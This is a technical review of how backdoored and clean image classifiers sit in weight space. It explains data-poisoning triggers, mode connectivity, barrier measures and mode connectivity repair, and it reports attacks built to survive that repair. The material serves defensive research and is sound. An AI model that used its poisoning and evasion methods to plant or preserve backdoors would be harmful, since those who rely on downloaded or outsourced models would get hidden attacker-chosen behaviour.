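# Loss-landscape geometry of backdoored and clean neural networks

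## Background on backdoors and loss surfaces

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. Without the trigger, the network performs much like any other network for the same task, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Security researchers care about backdoors because many people download trained models, or pay someone else to do the training, and have no good way to check what went into them. Researchers who study loss landscapes treat each network as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and ask where backdoored networks lie relative to clean ones. Most of their measurements come from image classifiers and may not apply to other kinds of model.

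### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they alter some of the training data but leave the training procedure alone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) represent this as replacing a few training examples (x, y), each an image with its correct label, with (x_p, y_t), the same image with a trigger inserted and a target label chosen by the attacker. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. Min and colleagues use 10%, 5% and 1%.

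Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, planted a backdoor using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They put a patch in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to class 1. They then trained a VGG network, a common type of image classifier, on the altered dataset. Because the patch perfectly predicts the label on those 5,000 images, the network learns to use it like any other useful feature. Two networks trained this way misclassified 15% and 13% of clean test images, compared with 12% for a network without the backdoor. When the test images had the patch, the two networks assigned the attacker's label to 99.93% and 98% of them.

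Those last two figures are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's target label. Backdoor error is one minus the ASR. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version in which the target depends on the image's true class. The ASR there was only about 87%, which makes sense, since the network has to recognise the image before it can give the target label for that class.

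Triggers come in many forms. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, sort twenty attacks by whether the trigger is visible, how much of the image it covers and whether it varies between images. Four types matter for the geometry:

- A patch is a small visible pattern in one part of the image, as in the example above and in the classic BadNets attack.
- A blended pattern is a faint overlay across the whole image.
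- A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image, so there is no single pattern to look for.
- A composite trigger is a combination of ordinary features, such as two kinds of object in one picture, each harmless alone.

Wu and colleagues also separate poisoning from attacks in which the attacker controls the training process. A poisoner has to accept whatever weights ordinary training produces, while an attacker who runs the training can add terms to the objective and steer the weights to an unusual region of the loss surface.

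### Two losses over the same weights

All the weights of a network can be written as one long vector w, and weight space is the set of all such vectors. A small classifier such as ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so its weight space has that many dimensions. A loss function assigns each point in weight space a number, which is low when the network does well on some data. The loss surface is that number pictured as height.

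The same weight space carries a different surface for each choice of data and labels. With f_w for the network and ℓ for the penalty on a single prediction, the two that matter here are:

clean loss: L_clean(w) = average of ℓ(f_w(x), y) over ordinary inputs with their true labels

backdoor loss: L_back(w) = average of ℓ(f_w(x_p), y_t) over triggered inputs with the target label

A network with a working backdoor has low clean loss and low backdoor loss, while a clean network has low clean loss but high backdoor loss. Training on data with poisoning rate p is roughly equivalent to minimising (1 − p)·L_clean + p·L_back, so in the CIFAR-10 example clean loss has nine times the weight of backdoor loss. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) plot the losses on benign and poisoned samples as separate landscapes, and the two can look quite different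 along the same path. So the claim that two networks "share a low-loss region" means little unless we know which loss it refers to. Backdoor loss can also rise while ASR stays the same, because ASR only counts predicted labels, and a network can become much less confident in the target label and still choose it every time.

### Curves of low loss

Until 2018, researchers commonly pictured trained networks at the bottoms of separate valleys in the loss surface. High error along straight lines between networks seemed to confirm this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights and evaluated networks with weights on the line segment between each pair. For VGG-16, test error reached 90% in the middle, the same as random guessing with ten classes. For two newer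 residual networks, the highest errors were 80% and 66%.

Then they let the path bend. Given two trained networks w₁ and w₂, they used a quadratic Bézier curve,

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1,

which starts at w₁, ends at w₂, and is pulled towards a third point θ in between. The endpoints stay fixed and only θ is trained, to minimise the average loss along the curve:

ℓ(θ) = E[L(φ(t))], with t drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

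In practice, each training step draws one random t, builds the network φ(t), computes its loss on some data and adjusts θ by gradient descent. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is 2t(1−t) times the gradient of L at φ(t), so the middle of the curve has the most influence and the ends have none. Drawing t uniformly does not spread the samples quite evenly along the curve, but Garipov and colleagues computed the average loss both uniformly in t and uniformly over length for the curves they found, and the values were very close.

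The resulting path between trained networks had nearly constant training loss and test error, even though the straight line between them did not. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution. The paths are not unique. Two bent paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had their bends 29.6 apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart. Networks partway along a path also made predictions different enough from an endpoint's that averaging the two improved accuracy, so the paths do not just pass through different parameterizations of one function.

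Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing using a method from molecular physics, which adjusts a chain of intermediate networks until it follows a low-loss path. For their deep networks, the error rate along the path rose by at most about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on the harder CIFAR-100. Their shallowest networks had a more noticeable barrier. They concluded that minima are better seen as points on a single connected manifold of low loss. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the paths to multi-dimensional volumes that join many separately trained networks.

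The L in the curve's training objective can be any loss on any data, and training keeps only that loss low. Someone with two suspect networks can therefore train the curve on clean data alone and check how the backdoor changes along it, which is the idea behind mode connectivity repair (MCR). Training the curve takes little data. Between two clean VGG networks, Zhao and colleagues trained curves on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and lost at most 5% of test accuracy, or 10% with 1,000 images. The least accurate network on the curve was usually near t = 0.5.

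A low-loss curve between a clean and a backdoored network is also weak evidence that the two are close if nearly any two good networks can be joined by one. To avoid such trivial connectivity results, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, reserved the word "basin" for regions whose models can be joined by straight lines without the chosen loss rising.

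### Straight lines and shared starting points

Some pairs of networks can be joined by a straight line in weight space along which the error stays low. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, named this special case linear mode connectivity and worked out when it holds. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random image distortions. They then measured the barrier, which is the largest rise in error along the line between the two trained copies, relative to the average error of the endpoints.

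With k = 0, so that the copies shared only their random initial weights, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one on the MNIST handwritten digits. The barrier vanished after a short period of shared training, the first 3% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the first 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. Frankle and colleagues also gave each copy of their CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were the same, so the late copies did not connect simply because they had less time to drift apart.

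Neyshabur and colleagues found the same dependence in fine-tuning, where training starts from a network already trained on something else. They fine-tuned weights pre-trained on ImageNet twice on each of several tasks, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches, and generally saw no barrier between the two resulting networks. They did see barriers between networks trained on the same tasks from random weights, even when both runs started from identical weights. On most of the tasks, the two fine-tuned networks were also much closer together in weight space than the two trained from scratch. The distances were 178 and 822 on clip art, but 200 and 255 on the X-rays.

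A shared starting point therefore helps only if it is already partly trained. This matters for backdoors because attackers and defenders both fine-tune. An attacker may train a clean network a little further on poisoned data, and a defender may train a backdoored network further on clean data. In both cases, the networks before and after fine-tuning share a trained starting point, so clean loss has a fair chance of staying low along the straight line between them. This is less likely for two networks trained from scratch, one on clean data and one on poisoned data.

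### Permutation symmetry

Part of the trouble with separately trained networks has nothing to do with what they compute. Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output,

f(x) = v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x).

With both output weights v set to 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the network computes |x|. The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1, which is a different point in weight space but the same function. At a fraction λ of the way along the straight line between the two points, the output is |1 − 2λ|·|x|. Halfway along, both input weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every x, even though the networks at the two ends both compute |x| and differ only in the order of their neurons.

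The same swap works in any layer. For a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a permutation matrix P, replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ reorders the hidden neurons without changing the network's function. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain that each training run settles into its own order because neither the usual random initialisation nor gradient descent favours one order over another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^35160 equivalent orders for VGG-16.

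The two-neuron network also shows why a curved path between two solutions can keep the loss low when a straight one cannot. With exactly two neurons, any gradual swap degrades the function at some point. A spare third neuron makes it possible to avoid this. The spare takes over one neuron's role, the freed neuron moves to its new role, and the others then change roles in turn. Draxler and colleagues make this argument for a small network that computes XOR, and suggest that large networks have plenty of such spare capacity.

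Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, for networks found by ordinary training, reordering the neurons of one network to match another removes the barrier between them. The evidence for this is good but patchy. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the neurons of two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found no barrier on the straight line between them, but this took very wide networks, about 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, *REPAIR* (2022) reports a barrier of 76% between two ResNet-50s even after alignment, which fell to 20% once the activations of the in-between networks were rescaled. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the results mostly support the claim that each pair of networks has a suitable reordering, which is weaker than the claim that each network has a single reordering that works with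 all the others. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering connects. Ordinary training does not seem to find these, but an attacker who controls the training might.

Without reordering, a loss barrier remains between networks of ordinary width, but very wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report a loss of about 2.7 points for a ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width. The loss barrier also came close to zero, but only after they recalibrated the averaged network's confidence.

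If a clean and a backdoored network of normal width are trained from different random weights, there will almost certainly be a loss barrier on the straight line between them, as there would be between two clean networks. So the barrier alone doesn't show that the backdoor had an effect. It is informative only when compared with a control, such as a pair of clean networks with the same architecture and training, or when the two networks start from the same trained weights or have had their neurons aligned.

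The first question about backdoored networks is whether they lie in the same region of low clean loss as clean networks, meaning that a path between the two can keep clean loss low. If so, we also want to know whether that path can be straight or must be curved, and where along it the backdoor stops working. The second question is whether the backdoor has its own direction in weight space. Subtracting a clean network's weights from a backdoored network's gives a vector, and moving along it might switch the backdoor on and off without changing clean loss. But the vector might also differ for each trigger and each training run, or there might be no single direction that separates the backdoor from everything else the network has learned.

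## Why a clean and a backdoored model can share a low-loss region

Every working backdoored network solves the clean task and also assigns the attacker's label to triggered images.

### One region inside another

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, define a low-loss region as the set of all weight vectors whose loss on a named dataset is at or below a named threshold. Using that definition twice, with a small threshold ε, gives

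C = {w : L_clean(w) ≤ ε}

B = {w : L_back(w) ≤ ε}

The backdoored solutions are the points in C ∩ B, while clean networks lie in C but outside B. Both therefore belong to the low-clean-loss set C by definition. Experiments can test whether C is connected, and whether the straight line between a clean and a backdoored network stays inside it.

By definition, a clean network lies outside B, so its backdoor loss is above the threshold, while a backdoored network's is below it. Backdoor loss changes continuously along any path between them, straight or curved, so every such path must cross the threshold. The two networks can therefore share a basin for clean loss without sharing one for backdoor loss.

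Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they connected an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one, meaning a network trained on images altered slightly to fool it. They trained the connecting curve on the ordinary loss. That loss had no barrier along the curve, but the loss on altered images did.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to a backdoor. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, with its position depending on the correct label, and trained one ResNet-18 on these images and another on images without boxes. The first network learned to read the label from the box, and the second ignored the box. Both do well on images with boxes, and the researchers could join them by a quadratic curve along which accuracy on those images stayed high, but it did not stay high when they removed the boxes or moved them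 at random. Unlike a trigger, the box agrees with the true label, so a network that relies on it can fail on ordinary images, whereas a backdoored network still classifies them well.

Lubana and colleagues also state, following earlier theory, that with enough spare weights, a continuous low-loss path joins any two minimisers of the loss on a dataset, however differently they make their predictions. This applies to a clean and a backdoored network that both minimise the loss on clean data. The path may not be short or simple. Lubana and colleagues found no straight low-loss path between their two networks, even after they reordered the neurons to match.

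All this assumes that C ∩ B is not empty. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a condition for this based on how many irrelevant sets of inputs a type of model can memorise in addition to learning the correct classifier. If this memorisation capacity is zero for the triggered inputs, no poisoning attack can succeed. If it is above zero, an attack exists, and a capacity of k allows k simultaneous attacks with different triggers. Large image classifiers have plenty of spare capacity.

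### Counting constraints

The backdoored region is smaller than the clean one, and *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) gives a way to estimate the difference. If a network has one output, fitting a training example exactly means satisfying one equation, f_w(x) = y, in the network's n weights. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, just as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface. The networks that fit all m training examples form a smooth set of dimension n − m. With ℓ outputs, each example supplies ℓ equations, so the dimension is n − ℓm. Adding k poisoned examples lowers it to n − ℓ(m + k).

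The attack by Zhao and colleagues altered 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The VGG-16 that Frankle and colleagues used has 14.7 million weights, and each image it fits imposes ten equations, one per output. By a rough count, fitting the 45,000 unaltered images would leave 14.25 million dimensions of solutions, and fitting the 5,000 poisoned images as well would leave 14.2 million, about a third of one per cent fewer. A clean network trained on all 50,000 original images satisfies as many equations as the poisoned one, so the poisoned network's solutions are a subset of those that fit the 45,000 shared images, but not of those that fit the full clean training set.

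Cooper's theorem assumes distinct inputs, more weights than equations, a smooth activation function, and either squared loss or a similar sum of powers of the errors. Poisoning doesn't violate the assumption of distinct inputs, because adding a trigger to an image makes it a different input. The theorem holds only generically, so it may need an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The set of solutions may also be empty. For certain smooth activation functions, Cooper proves that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests that they also exist at much smaller widths.

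The networks in most backdoor experiments do not meet these assumptions. They commonly use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it at finite weights. ResNet-20 also has too few weights, about 270,000 for 500,000 equations. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) notes that N data points impose at most N constraints, so the number of equations is only an upper limit on the constraints. Poisoned examples with the same patch and target label are very similar, so once a network fits some of them, the others probably constrain it little. I would treat the theorem as a reason to expect a backdoor to use up a small part of a large space, not as a measurement of any real network.

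A set can have millions of dimensions and still be disconnected. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) treats connectedness as a separate question from dimension. If a network is wider than it needs to be, the rearranged and duplicated versions of one minimal solution form a single connected set. It is less clear whether that set contains every zero-loss network, and for some small finite datasets an overparameterised ReLU network has isolated minima.

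### A model with two weights

A logistic classifier with two input features and two weights is small enough to work out by hand. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it predicts class +1 if the logit is positive and class −1 if negative. The loss on an input with label y is log(1 + exp(−y·logit)). The clean inputs are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The trigger adds (0, 1) to an input, and the attacker wants the model to assign every triggered input to class +1. Only the triggered class −1 input, (−1, 1), shows whether the attack works, because the other input's label is already +1.

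In this example, the clean model is (3, 0) and the backdoored model is (3, 6). Both give the clean inputs logits of 3 and −3. The clean model gives the triggered input a logit of −3, while the backdoored model gives it −3 + 6 = 3. Points on the line between the two models have the form (3, 6s), with s from 0 to 1, and give the triggered input a logit of −3 + 6s.

| s | Clean loss | Triggered logit | Backdoor loss | Attack success |
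|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −3 | 3.05 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.69 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 | 100% |

Clean loss is constant along the line because w₂ multiplies a coordinate that is zero in clean inputs. Backdoor loss falls steadily from 3.05 to 0.05. Attack success jumps from 0 to 100% at s = 0.5, where the logit changes sign, although neither loss changes abruptly there.

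If we set the threshold ε at the clean loss of these models, C is the half-plane w₁ ≥ 3 and B is the half-plane w₂ ≥ w₁ + 3. The backdoored solutions fill the wedge where the half-planes overlap, which has its corner at (3, 6). Here the backdoor narrows the region without lowering its dimension, because we allow a small loss instead of requiring an exact fit. With squared loss and exact fits, the dimension would fall as in Cooper's count. The clean example (1, 0) with target 1 gives the line w₁ = 1, and adding (−1, 1) with target 1 leaves only the point (1, 2).

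The second weight is the spare capacity. Without it, the model could not tell a triggered input from an ordinary one.

Clean data provides little training signal against the backdoor in this model. The gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of its input vector, so on clean inputs it has no component along w₂. Fine-tuning (3, 6) on clean data therefore leaves w₂ at 6 and slowly raises w₁. The backdoor fails once w₁ passes 6, but w₁ grows more slowly as the model becomes more confident, because the gradient shrinks. With small, constant steps, going from 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 3. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, would shrink w₂ faster, since the clean loss does not counteract the decay of w₂.

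Lubana and colleagues saw something similar in a ResNet-18. They trained it with boxes on 60% of the images and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. At a medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network classified 75.7% of images without boxes correctly and 98.4% of images with them. Accuracy was 23.6% when the boxes no longer matched the labels, which shows that fine-tuning had left most of the network's reliance on the boxes in place.

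The exact zero is special to this example. Suppose the second coordinate of the clean inputs varies a little, taking the values 0.2 and −0.2 equally often in both classes. Clean loss then rises from 0.05 at (3, 0) to 0.08 at (3, 6), and accuracy remains perfect. The more the clean data vary along the trigger's direction, the more a large weight in that direction raises clean loss. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for linear models with squared loss and a penalty on large weights: the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least.

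They also found that strengthening the training trigger while keeping the test trigger fixed raises clean accuracy, and that attack success peaks and then declines. This may be because a stronger training trigger requires a smaller weight. In the two-weight model, if the training trigger adds (0, a), a weight of w₂ = 6/a is enough for a logit of 3. A test trigger of strength 1 then produces a logit of −3 + 6/a, which is negative once a is above 2. The smaller weight also makes the model less sensitive to ordinary variation in x₂. Flynn and colleagues report the same pattern in a ResNet-18, which is far from linear.

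Deep networks use the same weights for many features, so we shouldn't expect their clean gradients to be exactly perpendicular to the backdoor direction. How close they are to perpendicular has to be measured.

### Two measures of a barrier

Researchers use the word "barrier" for two different quantities. Write L(s) for the chosen loss at a fraction s of the way along a path. Frankle and colleagues use the maximum minus the endpoint mean:

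max over s of L(s) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, use the excess over the chord, where the chord is the straight line on the graph between the two endpoint losses:

max over s of { L(s) − [(1−s)·L(0) + s·L(1)] }

When the endpoints have equal loss, measuring the barrier from their mean loss gives the same result as measuring it from the chord, the straight line between their losses. Frankle and colleagues compared copies of one network trained on the same data, so their endpoints had nearly equal loss. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) restricts the maximum-minus-mean definition to endpoints of roughly equal loss. Entezari and colleagues prefer the chord for unequal endpoints because it assigns no barrier to a loss that changes linearly between them.

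The choice of barrier measure matters a lot here because a clean and a backdoored network have very unequal backdoor losses. In the two-weight example, backdoor loss falls along the whole line from its maximum of 3.05 at the clean end. The endpoint mean is 1.55, so the first measure, the maximum minus this mean, gives a barrier of 1.50. The second measure, the excess over the chord, gives zero. Logistic loss is convex in the weights, so its graph along any straight line lies on or below the chord. At s = 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.69 and the chord is at 1.55.

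The 1.50 is half the difference between the endpoint losses. The maximum along any path is at least as high as the higher endpoint, so the maximum minus the mean of the endpoint losses is always at least half that difference. If backdoor error is 100% at the clean end and 0% at the backdoored end, every path between them has a "barrier" of at least 50 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues count anything under 2 points as no barrier.

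Switching to the chord doesn't fix this for backdoor error, because backdoor error is a step and not a convex curve. In the example, the error stays at 100% until s = 0.5 while the chord falls steadily, so the excess reaches 50 points just before the step. The peak excess depends on where the step falls. It is 25 points with (3, 12) as the backdoored model, where the triggered logit changes sign at s = 0.25, and 75 points with (3, 4), where the sign changes at s = 0.75. All these models have the same clean loss, lie on one straight line, and differ only in how strongly they respond to the trigger.

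A change in attack success along a path, even a sudden one, does not prove that two networks lie in separate basins. This matters for Min and colleagues' claim that backdoored and purified models lie in separate basins, which they based on backdoor error along straight lines. Better evidence would be a rise in clean loss between the two networks, or a backdoor loss that rises above both endpoint values. Comparing backdoor loss with the chord between its endpoint values can also miss a change, because a backdoor can disappear along a path without the loss exceeding the chord. It is safest to plot clean loss and backdoor loss along the whole path and report the barrier values too.

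### Controls for a fair test

A straight line between two networks is a fair test only if they started from the same trained weights or their neurons have been aligned. Even aligned networks can differ in the scale of their weights, which has nothing to do with the backdoor. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron has one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, rescaling changes them to 10 and 0.1. Halfway between the two versions, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and their product is about 3 instead of 1. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large. Entezari and colleagues argue that rescaling matters little in practice because ordinary training tends to balance the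 weights. Their argument is reasonable for a network trained on poisoned data, but an attacker who supplies finished weights can choose any scale.

A claim that two models share a low-loss region needs to specify the loss, including the inputs, the labels and whether the figure is a loss or an error rate. "Low loss on triggered images" could mean either that the network gives the attacker's label or that it gives the correct one, which are opposite outcomes. Neyshabur and colleagues formally define a basin relative to a given loss, which must be nearly constant inside a convex region and higher just outside it. For pairs of networks fine-tuned on photographs, they found such a region with an average test error of 21.1%, and errors within the region differed from that figure by an average of 0.4 percentage points or less. This result doesn't cover any other loss over the same region. With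 more than two networks, checking each pair is not enough, because *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) points out that performance can be good along the straight line between every pair while some mixture of all the networks performs badly.

A result must also specify the path and, for a trained curve, the training data. Lubana and colleagues tested curves trained with and without boxes for this reason. The choice of points sampled along the path matters as well. Entezari and colleagues measured barriers only at the midpoint because they found that this changed the result by less than 0.0001 for their pairs of ordinary networks. This shortcut is unreliable for backdoors. In the two-weight example with (3, 12), attack success is already 100% at the midpoint, so measuring only there would miss the change at s = 0.25.

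Finally, a fair test needs a matching pair of clean networks as a baseline. Lubana and colleagues attribute the lack of a straight low-loss path between their networks to the different cues the networks use, but ResNets of ordinary width often keep a barrier after alignment even when both are clean. Small effects need this baseline too. Kiss and colleagues found that moving a very wide ResNet-20 a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it the same distance in a random direction did not. Both networks in each pair were clean, so a similar rise in clean accuracy near a backdoored network would not, by itself, be evidence of an effect of the backdoor.

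## Attack success along curved paths trained on clean data

Zhao and colleagues introduced mode connectivity repair (MCR) with experiments on pairs of backdoored networks. They trained two networks on the same poisoned dataset and used them as the fixed endpoints of a quadratic Bézier curve. They then trained the curve's middle control point on 50 to 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs, and measured clean accuracy and attack success along the curve on 5,000 other images.

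### The original experiments

The backdoor worked almost every time in both CIFAR-10 VGG networks. On a curve trained between them with 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 classified 88% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to only 1.1% of triggered images. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, a ResNet at t = 0.2 along the curve had 96% clean accuracy and 2.5% attack success. Fine-tuning a backdoored ResNet on the same number of images gave the same clean accuracy but left attack success at 14%.

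The repaired VGG at t = 0.1 is still mostly one of the backdoored networks. The Bézier formula weights the near endpoint by 0.9² = 0.81, the bend by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the far endpoint by 0.1² = 0.01, and the bend's 18% share is enough to disable the backdoor. Backdoor error is close to zero at both ends, so both barrier measures give a rise of about 98 percentage points. Clean error does not rise at this point.

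Attack success stayed low from about t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also scored the triggered images against their true labels. Away from the ends of the path, the error followed the same trend as on ordinary images, so the networks there were recognising the pictured object despite the patch rather than giving the image a different wrong label.

The table shows the attack success that remained, in per cent, for each number of clean images.

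| Network and data | Method | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Curve, t = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Curve, t = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.7 | 8.7 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Curve, t = 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 14 | 7 | 29 | 63 | 60 |
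| VGG, SVHN | Curve, t = 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| | Fine-tuning | 11 | 10 | 13 | 30 | 61 |

Using fewer clean images mainly lowered clean accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 VGG, clean accuracy fell from 88% with 2,500 images to 63% with 50, while attack success stayed below 4%. Fine-tuning removed that network's backdoor equally well but left lower clean accuracy (46% with 50 images). In the other three settings, the curve usually left far less of the backdoor than fine-tuning did. Some of that gap may come from the fine-tuning hyperparameters, since in a separate test on the CIFAR-10 VGG with 1,000 images, fine-tuning at a low learning rate left attack success at about 40%.

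The result was stable across ten curves that Zhao and colleagues trained for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with different initialisations and learning rates. With 2,500 images, mean attack success was between 0.8% and 1.2% at each of the four points they report. The repair also worked when one endpoint was trained on a dataset with 30% poisoning and the other on a dataset with 10%.

### Why training on clean data can break the backdoor

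Training the curve on clean data does not constrain backdoor loss, and a likely reason that loss rises is where training starts. Peng and colleagues, who reimplemented the repair, start the bend at the midpoint of the two endpoints, so the initial curve is a straight line. Between separately trained networks, that line usually passes through networks that perform no better than chance, and there is no reason to expect the backdoor to survive there either. Clean training then restores performance on the clean task, but its loss does not reward restoring the backdoor.

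A small linear network shows how this could work. It has two hidden neurons for the clean task, with input weights u = (u₁, u₂) and output weights v = (v₁, v₂), so the strength of its clean response is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Two more neurons, with their own weights, handle the trigger. At one end of the curve, each task uses the first neuron of its pair, so u = v = (1, 0), and at the other end it uses the second, so u = v = (0, 1). Both tasks have strength 1 at both ends, but halfway along the straight line between them, u = v = (0.5, 0.5) and both strengths are 0.5.

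Training the bend on clean inputs moves the clean neurons' part of it from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.91, 0.91), which keeps clean strength above 0.97 along the whole curve. Clean inputs contain no trigger, so the trigger neurons receive no gradient. Their part of the bend stays at (0.5, 0.5), and backdoor strength still falls to 0.5 in the middle. If a triggered input's logit is −3 times the clean strength plus 5 times the backdoor strength, and a positive logit means the attacker's class, then the logit is 2 at both ends and about −0.5 in the middle. The backdoor therefore fails in the middle, while the clean task is almost unaffected.

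In this network the backdoor fails only between about t = 0.28 and t = 0.72, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' VGG it had failed by t = 0.1. In a deep network, the signal could weaken slightly at each of many layers, which would add up to an earlier failure. The example also implies that if the two ends are the same network, the trigger neurons should never move and the backdoor should survive along the whole curve.

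Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on input gradients. For each image, they computed how the loss changes with each pixel, and compared this gradient between a network on the curve and each endpoint. They defined the distance between two gradients as |s − 1|/2, where s is their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. The distance to the nearer endpoint was consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones. They conclude that networks on the curve respond to clean images much as the endpoints do, but respond differently to triggered images.

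This fits the error rates but adds little to them. The argument approximates the loss near an image by the loss at the image plus a gradient term, and assumes that the loss at the image is constant along the curve. That is roughly true for clean images, but the loss on triggered images scored against the attacker's label changes along the curve. The gradients therefore describe the backdoor's disappearance more than they explain it.

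### A curve along which the backdoor keeps working

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the repair. This attacker trains two backdoored networks and joins them with a curve trained on the poisoned dataset, adjusting the two end networks along with the bend. The backdoor then works along the entire curve, with a backdoor error below 5%. The attacker releases only the two ends, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean images.

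The defender's curve still disabled the backdoor, but only between roughly t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. With 2,500 images, the network at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. The near endpoint makes up 53% of the mixture there, compared with 81% at t = 0.1, so the defender had to move further from the released network. Fine-tuning did about as well against this attack, with 4.1% attack success.

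Two curves therefore join the same pair of networks. The backdoor works everywhere on one curve but fails in the middle of the other, so the barrier in backdoor error depends on the path. In terms of the sets defined earlier, both networks lie in a connected part of C ∩ B, where clean loss and backdoor loss are both low, but the defender's curve leaves B while staying in C.

The attacker adjusted the endpoints while training the curve, so the test shows only that such pairs exist. Ordinary mode connectivity suggests that unadjusted pairs behave the same way. Both networks are trained solutions for the poisoned dataset, so a curve trained on that dataset should keep the loss on it low. That loss is (1 − p)·L_clean + p·L_back, where p is the poisoning rate. If it is at most ε at some point on the curve, then the backdoor loss L_back is at most ε/p there, which is 10ε at a poisoning rate of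 10%.

### Backdoors that survive the repair

The first contrary result came within months. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network alongside the classifier to make a different trigger for each image, and trained the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 94.65% clean accuracy and the attack had a 99.32% success rate.

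When Nguyen and Tran applied MCR, backdoor error stayed close to clean error all along the curve, so the backdoor worked wherever the network classified clean images well. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. A repair is useful only if some point on the curve has low clean error and high backdoor error, as in Zhao and colleagues' VGG, where the gap was about 87 points at t = 0.1.

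Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested MCR on six attacks with a small residual network, WRN-16-1. They trained each curve for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). They first used the same backdoored network as both endpoints, then replaced one endpoint with a fine-tuned copy. The table gives the remaining attack success in per cent. In their main comparison, they took the repaired network from t = 0.3.

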